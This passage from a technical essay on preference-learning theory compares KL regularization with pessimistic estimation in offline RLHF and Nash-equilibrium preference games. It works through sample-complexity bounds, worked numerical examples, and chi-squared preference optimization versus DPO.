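Voting theory also offers a justification for the unregularized equilibrium. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) cites earlier work showing that this equilibrium approximates a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over options that no other distribution beats on average in majority comparisons. The regularized equilibrium also depends on the reference policy, so a different starting model would produce a different equilibrium from the same voters. In the three-response cycle, the preferences are symmetric across the responses,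 but the regularized equilibrium at η = 10 still favors y₁ because the reference policy does.

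## Does the KL term do the work of pessimism?

A pessimistic learner subtracts a penalty from its estimated payoffs, and the regularized objective also subtracts a penalty from the payoff. The pessimistic penalty depends on how well the data determine a response's payoff, while the KL penalty depends on how far a policy is from the reference policy. Chen and colleagues describe the effect of the KL term as "implicit pessimism", but the difference between the penalties matters, most of all for responses that the reference policy can produce and the dataset hardly contains.

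### Two tests of pessimism

In *Towards a Sharp Analysis*, Zhao and colleagues use both penalties in one method, for a single learner that observes noisy scores. The learner fits the scores by least squares, then lowers the fitted score of each response y to a prompt x by

Γ(x, y) = D(x, y) √(128 log(2N/δ) / (3n)).

Here N is the number of candidate score functions, and D(x, y) is the square root of the D² coefficient for y. The learner outputs the softmax policy for the lowered scores.

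This adjustment has two properties we can use as tests of pessimism. It shrinks as data accumulate, here like 1/√n. And with probability at least 1 − δ, it is at least as large as the error in every fitted score, so the lowered scores are lower bounds on the true ones.

Unlike a pessimism penalty, the KL penalty doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. For a given policy π, it is (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_ref), which doesn't depend on the number of comparisons. It also doesn't make the estimated objective a lower bound on the true one. Both objectives contain the same penalty, so they differ only by the payoff error. If the fitted preferences overstate a policy's win rate by 0.1, its estimated regularized value is also 0.1 too high, whatever η is.

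The KL penalty can differ sharply between responses that a pessimistic learner treats almost alike. Zhao and colleagues give an example with three responses and two features, in which the first response has one feature, the second has the other, and the third has both. Suppose the reference policy produced the data and gives the third response once in 1,000 samples, splitting the rest equally between the other two. The learner can predict the third response's score by adding the scores of the first two, so D² is only about 4 for the third response and 2 for each of the others. A pessimistic learner therefore penalizes the three by similar amounts. But the KL penalty for always giving the third response is 6.9/η, ten times the penalty for always giving the first.

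### How far a lucky response can rise

Chen and colleagues conclude from the softmax formula that a response the reference policy rarely gives will receive negligible probability regardless of its estimated payoff. The reference policy then keeps the learner away from such responses, so the learner doesn't need confidence intervals.

The argument is exactly right for responses with a reference probability of zero. For rare responses, whether it holds depends on η. Suppose the reference policy gives a response R once in 1,000 samples, all other responses are equally good, and only 25% of people prefer R to any one of them. If the reference policy also produced the data, R appears in about one of every 500 comparisons. If it appears only once, it has a one-in-four chance of winning. If it wins, a learner with no other information about R may conclude that R always wins, and so estimate its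 payoff against the other responses as 1.0, compared with 0.5 for the rest.

As in the two-response game, R's estimated advantage is 0.5 whatever the opponent does. The table shows how a plug-in learner uses this estimate. The third column lists the win rate of a rival that never gives R.

| η | Learned probability of R | Rival's win rate | Regularized shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 50.04% | 0.0004 |
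| 10 | 0.13 | 53% | 0.083 |
| 20 | 0.96 | 74% | 0.56 |

At η = 1, the reference policy prevents the error from mattering. At η = 20, a single lucky comparison makes the policy give R almost every time. The regularized shortfall is then larger than the loss in win rate because the learner also incurs a large KL penalty for moving to a worse response.

These numbers are consistent with the fast rate. A response that appears about once in n comparisons has a reference probability of about 1/(2n), so a false advantage of 0.5 raises its learned probability to at most about e^(η/2)/(2n). For any fixed η, this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n. But at η = 20 it is about 11,000/n, which gives no protection until the dataset contains well over 11,000 comparisons.

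"Implicit pessimism" is a fair name for one effect of the KL term. The ratio limit of Wu and colleagues removes the need for data on the learned policy, as the lower bound does in the pessimistic proof of Ye and colleagues. This works well when the penalty is strong and the data represent the reference policy. Chen and colleagues' theorem requires η to be at most 1/4, which keeps each response's probability below twice its value under the reference policy. Their argument is much less convincing at the penalty strengths developers tend to use.

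### A response missing from the data

More data eventually corrects errors caused by chance in the observed comparisons, but not errors about a response that never appears in the dataset. A response can be missing if the reference policy did not produce the dataset.

Suppose the reference policy gives a response R 10% of the time, but the data came from a different model that never gives R. The dataset then compares only the other responses, which are all equally good. These comparisons fit a game in which everyone prefers R to the rest and a game in which nobody does equally well. A plug-in learner may pick either game, and more comparisons of this kind won't make the wrong choice less likely.

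At η = 10, the regularized equilibrium gives R 94% of the time if everyone prefers it and 0.07% of the time if nobody does. A learner that wrongly believes everyone prefers R has a regularized shortfall of 0.66, and the opposite mistake leads to a shortfall of 0.29. At η = 1, the equilibria are much closer together, giving R 15% and 6% of the time, and the shortfalls are 0.052 and 0.040. The stronger penalty at η = 1 limits the damage, but more comparisons do not reduce the error.

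Pessimism is less obviously the right approach here than it is without regularization, because the regularized optimum also gives R, so the data never fully cover that optimum. For a single learner, pessimism means treating R as worthless and almost never giving it. If R is actually the best response, the loss at η = 10 is 0.29.

In a preference game, the version-space method of Ye and colleagues instead keeps both preference functions, because both are consistent with the data. Each function defines a game with value 1/2, so a policy's pessimistic score is 1/2 minus the larger of its two possible shortfalls. Maximizing this score minimizes the larger shortfall.

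| Learner | Probability of R at η = 1 | Worst shortfall | Probability of R at η = 10 | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in, wrongly favoring R | 15% | 0.052 | 94% | 0.66 |
| Plug-in, wrongly rejecting R | 6% | 0.040 | 0.07% | 0.29 |
| Pessimistic version space | 10% | 0.011 | 29% | 0.15 |

At η = 10, the cautious policy gives R almost three times as often as the reference policy. Avoiding an unknown response isn't safe in a game, because an opponent can still use it.

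Pessimism reduces the worst shortfall by a factor of more than four in this example, but no method can make the shortfall approach zero, because the dataset looks the same in both games. At η = 10, the best possible guarantee is a shortfall of 0.15. Improving on it requires data that compares R with another option. If the reference policy had produced the dataset, 50 comparisons would almost certainly have included R several times.

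### Using both penalties

Single-learner problems show most clearly what each penalty contributes, because researchers have analyzed them with pessimism, with KL regularization, and with both. The table uses Zhao and colleagues' comparison for data from the reference policy, omitting logarithmic factors. The first row adapts Xiong and colleagues' earlier bound for scores that are linear in d features.

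| Penalty in the objective | Pessimistic estimates | Samples needed | What the coverage factor measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, with the older proof | Yes | d/ε² | The optimal policy |
| KL, in *Sharp Analysis* | No | ηD²/ε | The worst-covered response |
| KL, in *Towards a Sharp Analysis* | Yes | ηD*²/ε | The optimal policy |
| Strongly convex, such as chi-squared | No | η/(αε) | No coverage factor |

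D*² averages the coefficient over responses from the optimal policy, instead of taking its largest value. Adding pessimism to the plug-in method replaces D² with D*² but leaves η/ε unchanged. Pessimism therefore improves the constant for a fixed problem, and the rate comes from the curvature of the KL penalty.

The first and third rows support this reading. Both methods are pessimistic and have the same objective, but the KL terms cancel in the older proof, as they do in the proof by Ye and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues show that, for linear scores, the resulting bound cannot fall faster than 1/√n unless the optimal policy's average features match a chosen baseline. They get the fast rate by keeping the squared error and using pessimism only to choose where to evaluate it in the proof.

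To see how that works, let Δ(y) be the estimated score of y minus its true score. The earlier single-learner bound is η times the average of Δ² under the policy at some point on the path from the true scores to the estimates. Let γ be the fraction of the path covered and G(γ) the average of Δ² at that point. For a single prompt, its derivative is

G′(γ) = η (E[Δ³] − E[Δ²] E[Δ]).

If every estimate is too low, then Δ is never positive, and the expression in brackets is minus the covariance between the size of an error and its square. Larger errors have larger squares, so that covariance is never negative. G therefore never increases along the path and is largest at the start, under the true optimal policy. Underrating a response makes the policy give it less often, so the error gets less weight. Overrating a response has the opposite effect.

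Overestimating the payoff of R, the response with reference probability 0.001, causes a larger loss than underestimating it. At η = 10, the loss is 0.115 if R's true payoff is 0 and the learner estimates 1, and 0.014 if the true payoff is 1 and the learner estimates 0. At η = 20, the losses are 0.80 and 0.16.

Pessimism reduces the sample-size bound more when the rare responses have low true scores. With separate score estimates for R and the rest, D² is 1,000. If R has a true score of 0.25 and the rest score 0.5, D*² at η = 10 is about 1.1, so pessimism reduces the bound by a factor of about 900. If R has a true score of 1 instead, the optimal policy gives it 13% of the time, D*² is about 130, and the reduction is only a factor of eight. At η = 20, the optimal policy almost always gives such a response, and the reduction disappears.

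Pessimism cannot remove the remaining coverage factor. Zhao and colleagues prove that when η exceeds about 2.8, for any C* between 2 and e^(η/4), some problems require at least a constant times C* log N · min(η/ε, 1/ε²) samples, where C* is again an upper limit on the ratio of the optimal policy to the reference policy. In their hard problems, the reference policy gives the better of two responses only once in C* samples. The better response scores higher by about log(C* − 1)/η, just enough to offset its rarity, so the optimal policy gives the two responses about equally often. At η = 20 and C* = 100, the difference in score is about 0.23, and only 1% of the samples provide information about the better response.

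The same paper extends the pessimistic method to comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model, with the same η/ε rate and a similar coverage factor. The extension does not cover general preferences. In simulations with two options, averaged over 100 trials, the loss fell roughly as 1/n. Coverage affected the loss under the KL penalty but not under the chi-squared penalty. An experiment on images of handwritten digits gave similar results. Under the KL penalty, a reference policy that answered "0" more than half the time did worse than a uniform one until the dataset was large. These experiments vary the penalty and the reference policy, but they do not compare the same KL method with and without pessimism, so it is less clear how much pessimism helps in practice.

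With a fixed set of options, pessimism improves only a constant, but when larger datasets come with more rare options, it can determine whether the learner improves at all. In Liu's earlier example, the number of rare options grows with the dataset, so D² grows as well, and only the pessimistic learner's loss approaches zero.

### The argument that KL is too weak

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* reaches almost the opposite conclusion from Chen and colleagues. It argues that KL regularization is too weak to prevent overoptimization, in which a model's true quality falls while its estimated reward keeps rising. Its remedy, χ²-Preference Optimization (χPO), adds a chi-squared penalty to DPO. DPO fits log z to the preference data, where z = π/π_ref, and χPO fits z + log z instead.

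With scores between 0 and 1, this small change lowers the limit on the ratio of learned to reference probability from e^η to order 1 + η. For the lucky response with reference probability 0.001, the mixed penalty gives a learned probability of 0.0045 at η = 10 and 0.009 at η = 20, compared with 0.13 and 0.96 under KL alone.

The chi-squared penalty also comes much closer to passing the two tests. A policy's expected payoff error is at most about √(Ce²), where C is the average of π/π_ref under the policy and e² is the mean squared error on data from the reference policy. For any penalty coefficient c,

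√(Ce²) ≤ cC + e²/(4c).

Since C equals a constant plus twice the chi-squared divergence, a penalty proportional to cC offsets the possible overestimate except for the last term. The squared error e² shrinks like 1/n, so if the developer lets c shrink like 1/√n, the last term does too. The penalized estimate is then nearly a lower bound on the true payoff, and the penalty shrinks as data accumulate.

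A similar calculation shows why KL does worse. By a standard inequality of Donsker and Varadhan, a policy's expected payoff error is at most

(1/η) KL(π ‖ π_ref) + (1/η) log E_ref[exp(η × error)].

The KL penalty covers the first term. Suppose the learner has n = 10,000 comparisons and overrates by 1 a group of responses with a total reference probability of 1/n. The second term is then 0.003 at η = 5, 0.075 at η = log n (about 9.2), and 0.54 at η = 20. The KL penalty therefore protects the ordinary payoff against such errors only while η is below about log n. Its coefficient can fall to about 1/log n, or 0.11, whereas the chi-squared coefficient can fall to 1/√n, or 0.01.

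Huang and colleagues use this weakness to prove a lower bound. In their simplest example, the reference policy gives a safe response half the time, each of two rare responses with probability 1/(2n), and a worthless fourth response otherwise. The safe response scores 1/2, one rare response scores 1, and the other scores 0. The learner knows all this except which rare response scores 1. In about 13% of large datasets, neither rare response appears, so the learner may pick the wrong one.

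If η = 2 log n, DPO then gives the bad rare response about half the time. With 10,000 comparisons and a coefficient of 0.01, χPO gives it only about 0.2% of the time. A stronger KL penalty avoids this failure, but a second construction adds a prompt on which a strong penalty makes the policy worse. In that construction, DPO may fall short of a well-covered policy by at least a constant divided by log n for any η, while χPO's shortfall is of order 1/√n. Halving 1/log n requires squaring the number of comparisons.

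This lower bound is compatible with the fast rates because it measures the expected score without a KL penalty. Its difficult case arises because η has to grow to approach the best unregularized policy. If η stays fixed, the learned probability of the bad rare response in the first example and the regularized loss are both of order 1/n. At η = 5 with 10,000 comparisons, the DPO policy gives that response about 0.1% of the time, even after DPO picks the wrong score function.

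That reply is only as strong as the case for wanting the regularized equilibrium, so it offers little reassurance to a developer who cares about win rates. In Huang and colleagues' summarization experiments, χPO and DPO had about equal win rates after one pass through the data at a coefficient of 0.05. After four passes, χPO's win rate was 48.0% and DPO's was 38.0%. Tuning may explain part of this gap, since the researchers searched over two parameters for χPO that DPO does not have. But it is unlikely to explain the much larger gap at a coefficient of 0.005, where DPO's win rate collapsed.

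### What remains for preference games

The lower bound against KL assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, and Huang and colleagues do not prove that the KL penalty is inferior for general preferences. In that setting, they prove that no method is guaranteed to succeed in the unregularized game when the data cover only the equilibrium, and they analyze an iterative version of χPO that learns by self-play.

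The iterative method fits a preference function by least squares. In each round it samples an opponent's response to each prompt from the current policy, uses the fitted preferences against that response as rewards, and updates the policy with the mixed penalty. With enough unlabeled prompts and responses, the unregularized duality gap of the average policy is at most about

s(C) + C log(|Π||L|/δ)/√n,

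for any C of at least 1, where Π is the set of policies and L is the set of candidate preference functions. The term s(C) measures how much better an unrestricted rival can do against the learned policy than a rival whose chi-squared divergence from the reference policy is at most C on every prompt. If rivals close to the reference policy are nearly as dangerous as any others, a small C is enough. This can be a much weaker requirement than unilateral coverage, but the rate is slow.

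The iterative method therefore does not show that pessimism is compatible with a fast rate in a preference game, and neither do the comparison tables in the papers on regularized games. The four earlier methods that Chen and colleagues list all have the slow rate, as do the two pessimistic methods in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*. Wu and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues all prove their fast offline rates for plug-in learners. It is unclear whether anyone has published a fast rate for a pessimistic method in a regularized game.

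However, such a rate seems to follow easily from existing proofs. The stability argument of Zhang and colleagues works for any estimated zero-sum payoff function whose error is small when one player keeps to the true equilibrium. Suppose we lower player 1's payoffs in their least-squares fit by an adjustment like Γ, without letting them fall below the smallest possible payoff. If Γ is at least as large as the original error, the new error is at most 2Γ. The squared error is then at most four times the bound for the plug-in learner, so the regularized gap still shrinks like 1/n. The same calculation works for player 2 if we add the adjustment instead. Pessimism therefore need not slow the rate, but this argument still requires unilateral coverage and makes the constant worse.

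A pessimistic method would be more useful if it reduced the coverage requirement, as it does for a single learner. The proof by Zhao and colleagues does not directly apply to games because it requires every payoff to be underestimated. A learner can ensure this when the opponent's policy is fixed, but in a game, lowering the estimated payoffs also changes the opponent's policy in the fitted game. If the fitted opponent is easier to beat than the real one, player 1 can overestimate the expected payoff of a response even when the payoff for every pair of responses is underestimated. Because errors can then have either sign, the average squared error may no longer be largest at the true equilibrium.
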